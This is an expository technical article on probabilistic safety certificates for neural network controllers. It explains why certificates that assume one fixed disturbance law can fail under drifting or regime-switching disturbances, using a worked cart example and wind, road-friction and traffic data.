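# Nonstationary and regime-switching disturbances in probabilistic safety verification of neural controllers

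## What a probabilistic safety certificate proves and what it assumes

A neural controller is a neural network that steers a physical system by taking in the system's state, such as the position and speed of a drone, and returning a command. Probabilistic safety verification is the part of control theory and formal methods that aims to prove, before deployment, that the steered system will stay safe with at least a stated probability, say 95%. The randomness comes from disturbances, which are inputs the controller does not choose, such as a gust, a patch of ice, or sensor noise. Every such proof therefore assumes a disturbance law, meaning the probability distribution of the disturbance at a given time step. Most proofs assume this law is the same at every step, but in weather and traffic it changes over time. How much of a proof still holds when the law changes depends on where the argument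 uses the law, and the standard argument uses it in one line.

### The closed loop

Time runs in steps k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The state x_k moves by the rule

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, π(x_k), w_k),

where π is the network, w_k is the disturbance, and f describes the plant, which is control theory's word for the thing under control. Engineers call this a closed loop because the controller's output feeds back into the state that it reads next. Once someone fixes a starting state, a network and a law for the w_k, every event in the life of the system has a definite probability.

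The designer marks some states as unsafe and picks a horizon N, the number of steps for which the guarantee should hold. A path is safe if it avoids the unsafe set at every step up to N. Reach-avoid is a stronger requirement because the path must also reach a target set before it enters any unsafe state. The lane-keeping task in Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues' *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) is a reach-avoid task, since the car has to get to its destination without leaving the permitted lanes. A car that stayed parked in its lane would be safe but would fail this task.

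A safety guarantee for a system whose noise has unbounded support, as Gaussian noise does, is useful only over a finite horizon N. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) points out that such a system enters the unsafe region with probability 1 if it runs forever. The tool in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) first tries to prove that failure has probability zero, then looks for a bound over infinite time, and turns to a finite horizon if the infinite-time bound is too weak to be useful.

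In principle one could compute the risk exactly. Let F_k(x) be the chance of entering the unsafe set within k steps from x. It equals 1 on the unsafe set; elsewhere F_0(x) = 0 and

F_k(x) = E[F_{k−1}(f(x, π(x), w))].

*Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) starts from the reach-avoid version of this recursion. The recursion is hard to compute because each step needs an integral at each of infinitely many states, and in a neural closed loop the integrand includes a network. A certificate avoids the integrals by replacing the equation with an inequality, which a single function can satisfy for all steps.

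### The supermartingale bound

Think of the certificate B as a danger score for states. Suppose that

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x;
- B(x) ≥ C for every unsafe x, where C is some positive number;
- E[B(f(x, π(x), w))] ≤ B(x) + c for every safe x, where c ≥ 0 is the growth constant, the most by which the expected score may rise in one step.

Then the probability of failure within N steps is at most (B(x_0) + Nc)/C. Mathiesen and colleagues use this bound with B scaled so that C = 1.

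The proof is short. Freeze the path at its first unsafe state, if it has one, and write B_k for the score of the frozen path at step k. Let M_k = B_k + (N − k)c, which is the present score plus an allowance of c for each step still to come. If the path has not failed by step k, then

(★) E[B(x_{k+1}) | everything up to step k] ≤ B(x_k) + c,

and since the allowance shrinks by c at the same time, the expected value of M_{k+1} is no greater than M_k. If the path has already failed, the score stands still and the allowance shrinks, so M cannot rise. Either way M is a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value, given the past, is no greater than its present value. It follows that E[M_N] ≤ M_0 = B(x_0) + Nc. At step N no allowance remains, so M_N is just the final score, which is at least C on every path that failed and never negative on the others. Hence C times the probability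 of failure is at most E[M_N]. Divide by C.

Only the line marked (★) uses the disturbance law. The rest would hold for any random process. The third condition is an inequality about the one law the designer specified, so deriving (★) from it also requires that w_k have that law at every step k and be independent of the past. Together, these are the assumption that the disturbances are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) with the specified law.

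The i.i.d. assumption is sufficient for (★) but not necessary. It is enough that at each step, given any possible history, the disturbance distribution keeps the expected rise within c. The distribution can therefore change from step to step without invalidating the bound, as long as it always satisfies this inequality.

### A twenty-step example

A system small enough to check by hand makes all this concrete. Let x be the distance of a cart from the middle of a track, with

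x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k + w_k and u_k = −0.5x_k.

The controller is a small neural network. Two ReLU units represent it exactly, as u = 0.5·ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(x), where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The cart starts at x = 0 and is unsafe when |x| ≥ 2, and the horizon is N = 20. A regime is a condition of the environment in which one disturbance law holds. In the calm regime, the w_k are i.i.d. with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1.

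Take B(x) = x². The closed loop is x_{k+1} = 0.5x_k + w_k, so

E[x_{k+1}² | x_k] = 0.25x_k² + 0.01 ≤ x_k² + 0.01.

That gives c = 0.01. On the unsafe set, x² is at least 4, so C = 4. Since B(x_0) = 0, the bound is 20 × 0.01/4 = 0.05. The cart therefore fails within twenty steps with probability at most 5%.

If the noise is Gaussian, the true calm risk is far lower than 5%. The standard deviation of x_k never exceeds 0.116, so the edge of the track is more than 17 standard deviations away, and the chance of touching it in twenty steps is below 10⁻⁶⁵. The certificate's bound is much higher because its calculation uses only the mean and variance of the noise, which other distributions share. Suppose w_k is zero except for a rare gust of +2 or −2, with a total probability of 0.25% per step. The mean is still 0 and the standard deviation still 0.1, but the cart now fails within twenty steps with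 probability 1 − 0.9975²⁰, or about 4.9%. A bound based only on the mean and variance therefore cannot be much lower than 5%.

Knowing more about the disturbance's distribution allows a tighter bound. With B(x) = x⁴ and Gaussian noise, similar algebra gives c = 0.00036 and C = 16, and the bound drops to 0.045%. But this certificate also depends on the fourth moment of the noise, the average of w⁴, which rare large gusts dominate. A tighter guarantee therefore tends to depend on more detailed claims about the disturbance, including claims about very rare events.

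### Reach-avoid certificates

For reach-avoid tasks Žikelić and colleagues introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale. Let ρ < 1 be the success probability to prove. A continuous function V qualifies if

- V(x) ≥ 0 for every state;
- V(x) ≤ 1 for every initial state;
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1−ρ) for every unsafe state;
- for some ε > 0, E[V(f(x, π(x), w))] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1−ρ).

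Their theorem guarantees that, with probability at least ρ, the system then reaches the target without first touching an unsafe state, with no time limit.

The "avoid" half is the earlier bound with c = 0. For ρ = 0.95, the score must climb from at most 1 to at least 20 before the path can reach an unsafe state, and since the score falls in expectation, the chance of such a climb is at most 1/20. This bound does not depend on the horizon because there is no growth to accumulate. The "reach" half comes from ε. The score loses at least ε per step in expectation, starts at 1 or below, and cannot go negative, so the expected number of steps before either the path enters the target or the score climbs to 1/(1−ρ) is at most 1/ε. One of the two must happen, and the climb has probability at most 1 − ρ, so the path enters the target first with probability at least ρ. Žikelić and colleagues get the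 same conclusion from the convergence theorem for supermartingales. If there is no target, ε has to be zero, because V cannot fall in expectation from its own lowest point. The certificate then proves only safety, and is the stochastic barrier function that Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas proposed in 2007.

The disturbance law sits in the fourth condition, in the expectation. Žikelić and colleagues take it over one specified distribution.

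### Checking the conditions through a network

One line of algebra was enough to verify the growth condition for the cart. Žikelić and colleagues use networks with two hidden layers of 128 units for both the controller and the certificate, and the expected next score then has no closed formula. A computer has to prove, in a finite number of steps, that the condition holds at every point of a continuous space.

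The first step is to lay a grid over the state space so that every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point. The link from grid points to all other states is a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the input of a function by a distance d moves its output by at most Ld. Let L_V, L_f and L_π be such constants for the certificate, the plant and the controller. Between a grid point and a state at distance τ, the present score can differ by at most L_V·τ and the expected next score by at most L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ. So the verifier demands a little extra at each grid point x̃:

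E[V(f(x̃, π(x̃), w))] < V(x̃) − τK, with K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1).

If that holds on the grid, the fourth condition holds everywhere it should.

The expectation on the left still needs an upper bound. The verifier also divides the range of the disturbance into cells, finds the highest score that any disturbance in each cell could produce, multiplies it by the cell's probability, and sums the results. It finds the highest score by interval propagation, which pushes a whole box of inputs through the network layer by layer and records the lowest and highest values each unit can take. The disturbance law enters the program as a list of precomputed cell probabilities.

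When a grid point fails the test, the verifier returns it to the training procedure as a counterexample. The training procedure adjusts the certificate, and also the controller if the designer allows it, then the loop repeats with a finer grid. The loop ends with a proof or a timeout, and a timeout does not show that the controller is unsafe.

The table shows how much coarse cells loosen the failure bound for the cart. For each of three ways of checking B = x², it gives the growth constant that can be certified and the resulting bound on the probability of failure within twenty steps. All three use the exact variance of the noise. The Lipschitz row also assumes that the noise never exceeds 1 in size, which gives K = 10.

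| Method | Cells of width 0.1 | Cells of width 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant for the whole track | c = 0.51, no useful bound | c = 0.06, bound 30% |
| Interval arithmetic on x and u separately | c = 0.0225, bound 11.25% | c = 0.010125, bound 5.06% |
| Bounds that keep u as a linear function of x | c = 0.0125, bound 6.25% | c = 0.010025, bound 5.01% |

The bound in the Lipschitz row is loose because it applies the steepest slope of x², found at the edge of the track, to the middle as well. Plain interval arithmetic loses less, but it still treats u and x as if they varied independently. Mathiesen and colleagues use linear bounds for similar reasons, and split cells where the bounds are loose. On a model of vehicle dynamics, they certified 87% safety with a network of three hidden layers, while the older polynomial certificates gave 0% or ran out of computing resources.

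A high threshold ρ makes the check harder. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, observe that V must rise from 1 to 1/(1−ρ) between the initial and the unsafe states, so its Lipschitz constant is at least that increase divided by the distance between them. For ρ = 99.9999%, V must reach a million. They therefore train the logarithm of V, which only has to reach about 13.8. Žikelić and colleagues had verified probabilities between 90.4% and 93.3% on their three test systems; Badings and colleagues could verify 99.9999%.

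That is an advance in checking certificates, but it does not make the assumed law more accurate. A guarantee of one failure in a million leaves little room for error in the list of cell probabilities. If the list omits a fatal gust that occurs in one run out of 100,000, the true risk is at least ten times the certified limit of one in a million.

The number of cells also grows quickly with the dimension of the state. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, build the cell-wise bounds into the training loss, so that a loss of zero proves the conditions hold. They do this for systems with up to five dimensions. At ten dimensions they use random samples of the state instead, which support only the weaker claim that, with high confidence, the conditions hold everywhere except on a small set of states.

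### One law for every step

Papers in this field state the assumption of a fixed disturbance distribution explicitly, usually in a line of the problem statement. The barrier method in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) needs only a finite sample of past disturbances, whereas earlier methods of this type, according to the paper, require full knowledge of the distribution. With confidence at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the sample, a system that passes the check stays safe over the horizon with probability at least 1 − ε. This guarantee still assumes that the sample and all future disturbances are drawn independently from the same distribution, so the distribution may not change between sampling and use, or from one step to the next.

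Mazouz and colleagues use a time-varying certificate, with a separate function for each number of steps remaining, but their problem statement assumes i.i.d. disturbances. Their finite-horizon proof goes step by step, and it seems to allow a different disturbance distribution at each step, provided each step's distribution is known in advance.

Other papers make the assumption by using a transition rule that does not change over time. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) model the environment with a single transition kernel, which gives the probabilities of the next state based only on the current state and action. Kong and colleagues work in continuous time and model the noise as Brownian motion, whose increments over intervals of equal length have the same distribution. The functions that scale this noise depend only on the state.

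Assuming one disturbance law for all steps simplifies the proof, because a single inequality per state covers the whole run and the horizon enters only as a multiplier of c. Without that assumption, someone has to check the inequality for every law that might hold, or else specify something about when each one will. Each theorem above holds under its stated assumption, but does not establish whether that assumption describes the environment where the controller will run. For the cart, the "at most 5%" bound holds if each of the twenty disturbances, given the past, has mean zero and a standard deviation of at most 0.1, and the certificate contains no information on whether that is so. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) write in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* that the guarantees of this whole family of methods depend on a model of the world fixed at design time,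 and that an environment that departs from the model can invalidate them.

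## Stationary, drifting and regime-switching disturbances

The i.i.d. assumption requires the disturbance w_k to have the same law at every step and to be independent of the past, and either condition can fail without the other. To distinguish these cases, let μ_k be the marginal law of w_k, which a histogram of w_k over many runs would estimate.

### Six kinds of disturbance

Disturbances are i.i.d. if

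P(w_k ∈ A | w_0, …, w_{k−1}) = μ(A)

for every step k and every set A of possible values. Thermal noise in a sensor's electronics comes close to this.

Stationarity is a weaker requirement. It demands that the block (w_k, …, w_{k+m}) have the same joint distribution for every k, whatever the length of the block, so the statistics of a stretch of data do not reveal when the stretch began. The histogram is then the same at every step, but neighbouring values may depend on each other. Gusts that outlast one control step are an example, and the simplest model for them is an autoregression, in which each value is a fraction of the last one plus fresh noise:

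w_{k+1} = a·w_k + e_k, with |a| < 1 and i.i.d. e_k.

Dependence alone can invalidate the cart's certificate. Suppose each gust pushes with strength 4/3 for two steps in the same direction, left or right with equal chance, and gusts fill 0.5625% of all steps. The disturbance still has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. But the first push moves the cart from 0 to 4/3, and the second moves it to 2/3 + 4/3 = 2, which is the edge of the track. The cart fails within twenty steps with probability about 5.2%, above the certificate's 5% bound. A designer who knows about the dependence can include the last disturbance in the state and treat only the new noise as random, but the certificate then has more dimensions.

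In a periodic process, the block starting at step k + T has the same joint distribution as the block starting at step k, for one fixed period T such as a day. In *Markov-switching autoregressive models for wind time series*, Ailliot and Monbet (2012) found a daily cycle in wind speed on the island of Ouessant, off Brittany. The mean wind speed peaks at noon, and the daily swing is larger in summer than in winter. Transition probabilities can also vary with the time of day, as in the model of a wind turbine in Portugal in *A cyclic time-dependent Markov process to model daily patterns* (2013).

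Drift is a gradual change in the law:

dist(μ_k, μ_{k+1}) ≤ δ for a small δ,

where dist is some measure of how far apart two laws are. No single step changes much, but the changes can add up. The output of a wind farm drifts as its turbines age, fail and go through maintenance, as Pinson and Madsen (2012), in *Adaptive modelling and forecasting of offshore wind power fluctuations*, point out.

At a change point the law jumps once and stays where it lands:

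μ_k = μ for k < τ, and μ_k = ν for k ≥ τ.

Long weather records contain such jumps for reasons unrelated to weather, such as new instruments and relocated stations (Ailliot and Monbet).

Regime switching also involves jumps, but the law keeps returning to the same few alternatives:

w_k has law μ_{r_k}, where r_k ∈ {1, …, M} is the regime at step k.

The standard pair of regimes is calm and storm. In most models, the regime r_k follows a Markov chain, which goes from regime i to regime j with probability p_ij at each step. The verification models called Markov jump systems share this structure. The dwell time is the number of steps a regime lasts before the next switch. If the p_ij are constant, regime i lasts exactly d steps with probability p_ii^(d−1)·(1 − p_ii), and 1/(1 − p_ii) steps on average. This geometric distribution is memoryless, so the time remaining in a storm has the same distribution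 whether the storm has lasted ten hours or has just begun.

The transition probabilities p_ij need not be constant. *Asymptotic Properties of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in Regime-Switching Models* (2020) covers chains in which they depend on observed data, and in *Non-homogeneous hidden Markov-switching models for wind time series* they depend on past wind.

### Stationary, and still outside the certificate

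It is tempting to file regime switching under "nonstationary". Often that is wrong, and the cart shows why it matters.

The cart can also have a storm regime, in which w_k still has mean zero but a standard deviation of 0.3. A calm step leads to another calm step with probability 0.99, and a storm step leads to another storm step with probability 0.93. Calm spells then last 100 steps on average and storms about 14. In the long run, one step in eight is stormy, because that is the only share at which switches into storms are as frequent as switches out of them (7/8 × 0.01 = 1/8 × 0.07). Statisticians call such long-run shares ergodic probabilities, as does *MSTest* (2024), which describes a software package for testing Markov-switching models.

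Now let the regime at step 0 be random, with a 1/8 chance of storm. The chance of storm is then 1/8 at every later step, and a block of disturbances has the same joint distribution wherever it starts. So this disturbance is stationary, although it switches between two laws.

A process that switches regimes can also be stationary, even if one regime is explosive, meaning that its values would grow without limit if that regime lasted forever. *Estimating weak Markov-switching AR(1) models* (2025) states this explicitly. In *Asymptotic properties for weak Markov-switching AR(p) models*, Boubacar Maïnassara, Bra and Rabehasaina (2026) study autoregressions whose coefficients switch with a hidden Markov chain. One of their conditions for stationarity is that the influence of old values fades on average over the switches, so it need not fade in every regime.

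Suppose a designer pools a long record of the cart's disturbances and gets a variance of 7/8 × 0.01 + 1/8 × 0.09 = 0.02. With B(x) = x² and c = 0.02, the certificate gives a failure probability of at most 20 × 0.02/4 = 10%. The record is stationary and the variance is correct, but after a storm step the next disturbance has a mean square of 0.93 × 0.09 + 0.07 × 0.01 = 0.0844, more than four times the growth that line (★) allows. The controller's pull makes up for this except within about 0.29 of the middle of the track, where the proof fails.

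If the disturbances are the rare gusts of ±2 from the first section, matching the two variances requires a gust probability of 0.25% per step in calm weather and 2.25% in a storm. A cart then has about a 24% chance of failing within twenty steps if it starts in a storm, and about a 7% chance if it starts in calm weather. Weighting the two starts by how common they are gives an average of 9.1%.

The 10% bound holds as an average over starting conditions because, in both regimes, the next disturbance has zero mean whatever came before, so the expected squares add up. It does not guarantee 10% for an operator who launches in a storm. If that mean is not zero, even the average bound can fail, as it did with the two-step gusts.

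A nonstationary disturbance can also satisfy line (★). If a disturbance has zero mean and its standard deviation, given the past, varies irregularly between 0.05 and 0.1, it satisfies (★) with the original c = 0.01, whether or not it is stationary. A stationarity test therefore doesn't determine whether (★) holds.

### A switch or an outlier?

A burst of large disturbances may mean that the regime has changed, or it may be chance under an unchanged heavy-tailed distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a Gaussian would.

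If each of the cart's steps were stormy with probability 1/8, independently of all other steps, the histogram of w_k would be exactly the same as for the Markov chain, so no amount of data in a histogram could distinguish the two cases. But the disturbances would be i.i.d. and the 10% certificate would be valid. With the ±2 gusts, the cart would fail with probability 9.5% in any weather.

The order of the data can distinguish the Markov chain from the i.i.d. mixture. If storms persist, large values cluster, and the squares of successive disturbances correlate. With Gaussian noise in each regime, the correlation between w_k² and w_{k+1}² is about 0.22 for the Markov chain and zero for the i.i.d. mixture. The Markov chain's correlation is multiplied by 0.92 for each further step of separation. If the data are i.i.d., the correlation can be estimated to within roughly 0.03 from a record of 1,000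 steps, which contains about nine storms, so a value of 0.22 would be easy to detect.

The test is much weaker for the dangerous events. If the regimes differ only in how often a ±2 gust occurs, 1,000 steps contain five gusts on average, too few to show much clustering. Clustering can also arise without discrete regimes, either from a slow drift in the variance or, as in economists' models of financial volatility, because the size of one shock influences the size of the next. Boubacar Maïnassara and colleagues allow for such effects inside each regime by requiring the noise to be uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. A record with a single storm is not enough to distinguish a regime that will come back from a change point.

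The paper fits two regimes to the hour-to-hour changes in wind speed at 100 metres above the ground in the Berlin region for January 2024. The noise is 27 times larger in the volatile regime than in the quiet one. About three in ten hours are volatile, but the estimated probability of leaving the volatile regime after one hour is 0.9996, so two volatile hours almost never occur in a row. The paper describes an alternation between low-volatility and high-volatility phases, but "phase" seems too strong a word for isolated volatile hours.

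In the same paper, Boubacar Maïnassara and colleagues note that the first half of the month had mostly light to moderate wind and the second half stronger, more volatile wind. The fitted regimes do not capture this change. A fit with three regimes gives different results again. Its table of estimates lists a 0.9994 chance that the volatile regime continues, which would mean spells averaging well over a thousand hours in a 743-hour record, but the accompanying text says the regime ends almost at once. The researchers had no formal test for the number of regimes and chose two because the result was easier to interpret. I would not use a dwell time from either fit in a safety proof.

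### Wind

Better evidence for lasting regimes comes from longer records. Ailliot and Monbet used 49 years of a 51-year record of wind speeds at Ouessant, with one reading every six hours. They fitted each month separately to remove seasonal effects. For January they chose three regimes, each with its own autoregression on the last two readings. The prediction error has a standard deviation of 1.65 m/s in the steadiest regime, 2.66 m/s in the middle one and 3.44 m/s in the roughest. This error corresponds to w_k in a certificate whose state includes the last two readings.

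Pinson and Madsen studied ten-minute averages of power output from two Danish offshore wind farms, Nysted and Horns Rev, using most of a year of data from each. They found two regimes at Nysted and three at Horns Rev.

The table compares these fits with the Berlin fit. The dwell times for the wind farms and Berlin follow from the published transition probabilities as 1/(1 − p_ii). The last column gives the ratio of the largest noise standard deviation to the smallest.

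| Record | Regimes | Average dwell time | Ratio of noise size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouessant, wind speed every 6 hours, January | 3 | 2.7 to 5.9 days | 2.1 |
| Nysted, power every 10 minutes | 2 | 3.1 hours (rough), 6.4 hours (smooth) | 5.3 |
| Horns Rev, power every 10 minutes | 3 | 1.9 to 3.6 hours | 170 |
| Berlin, hourly change in wind speed | 2 | 1 hour (volatile), 2.2 hours (quiet) | 27 |

Pinson and Madsen also give a time scale of 15 to 40 minutes for the switching. This is the expected return time, not the dwell time. It is the average wait until the farm is next in a given regime, including the many cases in which the regime continues into the next ten minutes.

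The factor of 170 also needs careful interpretation because power is a bounded and strongly nonlinear function of wind speed. Turbines that stand still or run at full output can produce an almost constant signal even when the wind varies considerably. For a drone or a ship, the ratio at Ouessant is probably the better guide, though readings six hours apart contain no information about individual gusts.

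The Ouessant and wind-farm regimes last a similar number of data steps, between 11 and 38 on average, but their durations in hours differ by a factor of up to 75. A fit tends to find regimes on the time scale that its sampling interval can resolve, and the weather has structure on many scales, so a designer can't look up a single dwell time for the wind. Controllers update far more often than any of these records were sampled. With a control step of a tenth of a second, the rough regime at Nysted would last about 110,000 steps, while a twenty-step run would last two seconds. If those were the only regimes, a switch during a short run would be rare, and the main danger would be starting in the wrong regime.

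There is good reason to think that the roughest regime at Ouessant has a physical cause. The model used only wind speeds, but when Ailliot and Monbet checked the wind directions afterwards, the roughest regime occurred mainly with wind from the south-west, where low-pressure systems arrive from the Atlantic. The other two regimes had similar wind directions, so the case for treating them as separate weather types is weaker. Two regimes scored slightly better than three on a standard statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters. Ailliot and Monbet kept the third because it reproduced the length of storms better, which is a good practical reason but doesn't show that the regime is physically real.

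*Hidden Markov model for discrete circular-linear wind data time series* (2017) also finds three regimes, but estimates their number from the data. Their mean wind speeds are 3.9, 8.6 and 13.1 knots, and the paper interprets them as calm, transition and storm. The probability of staying in a regime is above 0.75 for all three, even at the low end of its uncertainty range, so each lasts at least four time steps on average. The storm regime also has south-westerly wind, as in the previous study.

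The cause of the switches is less certain at the wind farms. Pinson and Madsen suspect weather fronts and rain showers, but they state that no measured variable yet explains the switches. The evidence for the regimes is that the switching model predicts better than an ordinary autoregression. It reduced the error of single-value forecasts at Nysted by only 2.6%, but it improved forecasts of the whole distribution by more than 7% at both farms, so the regimes differ mostly in the size of the fluctuations. The share of outcomes inside the forecast intervals still missed its target by up to 6%, and the intervals at Horns Rev were generally too narrow. Pinson and Madsen suggest that the Gaussian noise in each regime may be the cause. Forecasters can correct such errors afterwards, but the errors are more serious for a safety proof because the risk comes from the tails of the distribution.

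Both long studies also found that the switching model itself changed over time. Pinson and Madsen got their best forecasts when they gave old data gradually less weight, with an effective memory of about a week. At Ouessant, the stormy regime lasts longer in winter than in summer, and the frequency of the regimes varied over decades, with more rough weather in the early 1960s than in the early 1950s or 1970s. One wind record can thus contain daily and seasonal cycles, switching and a slow trend, and a chain with constant transition probabilities describes only part of it.

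### Road grip

For terrain, unlike wind, the physical cause of the regimes is obvious, but good figures for their duration are hard to find. Water, snow or ice on a road changes the friction coefficient, which is the ratio between the greatest horizontal force a tyre can transmit and the load on it. *Learning to cooperatively estimate road surface friction* (2023) tests its estimator on coefficients from 0.2 to 1. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 20 metres to brake to a stop at a coefficient of 1 and about 100 metres at 0.2. This fivefold difference reflects the range of coefficients tested, not a measured ratio between two regimes.

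Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, explains that friction measurements are scarce because friction is hard to observe until the tyre is close to its limit of grip, which rarely happens in ordinary driving. His method picks out the moments of high slip in a recorded drive and interpolates between them. He tested it in simulation, on a route with patches of known friction, so he chose the patch lengths himself.

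The same paper contains two models of how friction changes. The simulated road has patches where friction changes abruptly, which amounts to regime switching. The standard estimators that Ojala compares against treat friction as a random walk, which is a form of drift. A random walk is convenient for an estimator that updates its value a little at a time, but friction jumps when a car drives from wet asphalt onto ice.

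Even a racing circuit with timed laps gives little information on dwell times. In *A Hidden Markov Analysis of Wet-Weather Tyre Crossover in Formula One*, Lin and Sharpe (2026) infer three track regimes (dry, damp and wet) from lap pace and rainfall. They group 642 laps by 19 drivers into 33 successive time bins, from which they estimate 15 parameters. They fix the transition probabilities in advance, so the dwell times that the model implies are an assumption. Although the regimes have a clear physical meaning, the fit still depends on its starting point, and one of three starting guesses led to a much worse solution than the other two.

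Road grip also differs from wind because much of its variation is spatial. Ojala maps friction against distance along the route. A 100-metre patch of ice lasts five seconds at 20 metres per second and ten seconds at half that speed, so the dwell time depends on how fast the controller drives. A Markov chain that switches regimes independently of the car's motion cannot represent this, so the regime has to depend on the car's position.

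### Traffic

For an automated car that follows another vehicle, the main disturbance is the other driver's acceleration. Zhang, Wu and Sun (2025), in *Markov Regime-Switching Intelligent Driver Model for Interpretable Car-Following Behavior*, start from a standard formula that computes a driver's acceleration from speed, gap and relative speed. They argue that real drivers respond to the same situation in different ways, and that a formula with one set of parameters averages over these responses. The cart's pooled variance of 0.02 has the same defect, since it differs from the variance in both calm and storm conditions.

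Zhang and colleagues model driving with two hidden Markov chains. One represents the driver's current behaviour, such as aggressive acceleration or steady following, and the other represents the surrounding traffic, such as free flow, congestion or stop-and-go. Each combination of behaviour and traffic has its own parameters. They fitted the model to HighD, a dataset of recorded vehicle trajectories, and report that it separates drivers' behaviour from traffic conditions.

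The congestion chain has a clearer physical basis than the other, because congestion reflects the density of vehicles, which a roadside sensor can measure. "Aggressive" is a name that a researcher gives to a cluster of parameter values after the fit. The researcher also partly chooses the number of clusters, and *Analysis of Volatility in Driving Regimes Extracted from Basic Safety Messages* (2018), which uses data that connected vehicles broadcast to each other, sets up models with both two and three regimes. For a certificate, the labels matter less than the spread of the lead car's acceleration in each regime and the distribution of dwell times, both of which the fit has to supply.

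Zhang and colleagues note that an ordinary hidden Markov model forces the dwell time in each regime to follow a geometric distribution, which may not match how long drivers keep up a behaviour. The most likely duration under this distribution is always a single step, so a model with steps of a fraction of a second predicts that many regimes will end almost immediately. A hidden semi-Markov model avoids this by giving each regime its own distribution of durations, but a certificate must then also track the time already spent in the regime.

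Their two chains are also independent by construction. On a real road, a car that brakes hard can set off a stop-and-go wave, so one driver's behaviour can change the traffic regime for the drivers behind. An automated car can do the same, so its controller can influence a regime that the certificate treats as given.

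## How a certificate for one regime fails when conditions switch

A designer who has certified a controller under a disturbance law μ usually wants to conclude that the controller will be safe in operation. That conclusion needs more than the proof. The whole inference has five premises:

1. Under μ, the expected score rises by at most c in one step from any safe state.
2. In operation, each disturbance has law μ, whatever happened before.
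3. The run starts in a state with a low score and lasts at most N steps.
4. The probability in the theorem is the one the operator needs, for a run that starts today in today's weather.
5. If μ came from data, the data represent the conditions of operation.

The verifier establishes only the first premise. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) notes that probabilistic methods typically also need the second, with the same distribution at verification and deployment. A regime switch can break any of the last four premises, and the consequences depend on which one breaks.

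### A storm in the twenty-step example

Suppose the storm is stronger than in the previous section, with mean-zero Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 instead of 0.3. The cart's expected next score is then 0.25x² + 1, but the certificate allows at most x² + 0.01. The condition therefore fails wherever |x| < 1.15, which is more than half of the track.

A false condition does not show that the cart is unsafe, because the 5% bound could still hold for another reason. Refuting the bound requires a lower bound on the risk that is above 5%.

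Suppose the cart is at a safe state x when a storm step begins. The controller brings it to m = 0.5x, and then the noise acts. The cart fails if |m + w| ≥ 2, which has probability

q(m) = Φ(−(2 − m)) + Φ(−(2 + m)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The derivative of q is φ(2 − m) − φ(2 + m), where φ is the bell curve. For positive m, the point 2 − m lies closer to zero than 2 + m, so the derivative is positive and q rises. By symmetry q also rises as m moves away from zero in the negative direction. Its minimum is therefore at m = 0, where it equals P(|w| ≥ 2) = 4.55%.

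A cart that is still safe at the start of a storm step thus survives that step with probability at most 95.45%, whatever its position and history. Over n storm steps, the probability of survival is at most 0.9545ⁿ. The certified limit on the probability of failure was 5%, but the actual probability is at least about 61% if the storm lasts all twenty steps and at least about 37% if it fills only the last ten.

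The actual risk over twenty storm steps is about 75%, higher than the lower bound, because this controller brings the cart only halfway back to the middle at each step. A controller with u = −x would always make m zero and fail with probability 61%. No controller can do better, since q(m) is at least 4.55% for every m. Neither a new certificate nor a retrained network would help in this storm, so the operator would need a wider track, a stiffer cart or a rule against running in such weather.

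### Void proofs and unsafe systems

A single stormy step among the twenty voids the proof of the 5% bound. With the correct growth constants, the same argument proves a bound of only (19 × 0.01 + 1)/4, or about 30%. But the cart's true risk is 4.6% if the noise in calm weather is Gaussian, so the certified limit happens to hold. With two stormy steps, the risk is at least 9% and the limit is false.

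The milder storm, with a standard deviation of 0.3, shows that a violated condition is a poor guide to danger. If this storm lasts all twenty steps, the growth condition fails within 0.33 of the middle of the track, and the correct constant, c = 0.09, gives a bound of 45%. The violation is the same whether the noise is Gaussian or consists of rare gusts of ±2 with the same variance, but the true risk is below one in a million with Gaussian noise and 37% with the gusts.

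Giacobbe and colleagues use a robot on a hill to illustrate a harmless violation of a certificate's condition. The robot starts at distance 10 from its target and moves 0.01 forwards or backwards at each step. On flat ground it slips backwards a quarter of the time, so the distance falls by 0.005 per step on average. The certificate is the distance, and the condition is that it must fall by at least 0.005 per step in expectation. A slope between distances 7 and 3 makes slips more likely. On the gentlest slope they tried, the robot still advances by 0.00375 per step on average at the steepest point. The condition is false everywhere on the slope, and in the median run it failed at 69.5% of the steps after the robot first reached the hill.

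The robot still reaches the target with probability 1, because the theorem holds for any positive rate of decrease. A designer who knew about the slope could replace 0.005 with 0.00375 and keep the certificate. Only the bound on the expected travel time would change, from 2,000 steps to about 2,670.

A certificate's condition breaks more easily when it has less slack, which is the gap between the rise it allows and the rise that actually occurs. Giacobbe and colleagues also tested a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard linear controller, and set the allowed change equal to the expected change under the original noise. That left no slack, so scaling the noise by a factor of 1.05 violated the condition at every step. The cart has no slack at x = 0 either, so 5% more noise invalidates its proof too. If the designer knows the new noise distribution, though, the guarantee weakens only slightly,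 with c rising to 0.011025 and the bound rising from 5% to 5.5%.

A condition can also hold on average along a path but fail at individual steps. In a model of a heated building with a 12% loss of heating power, the condition failed at 37.6% of the steps in the median run, although the average over all steps stayed within the allowance.

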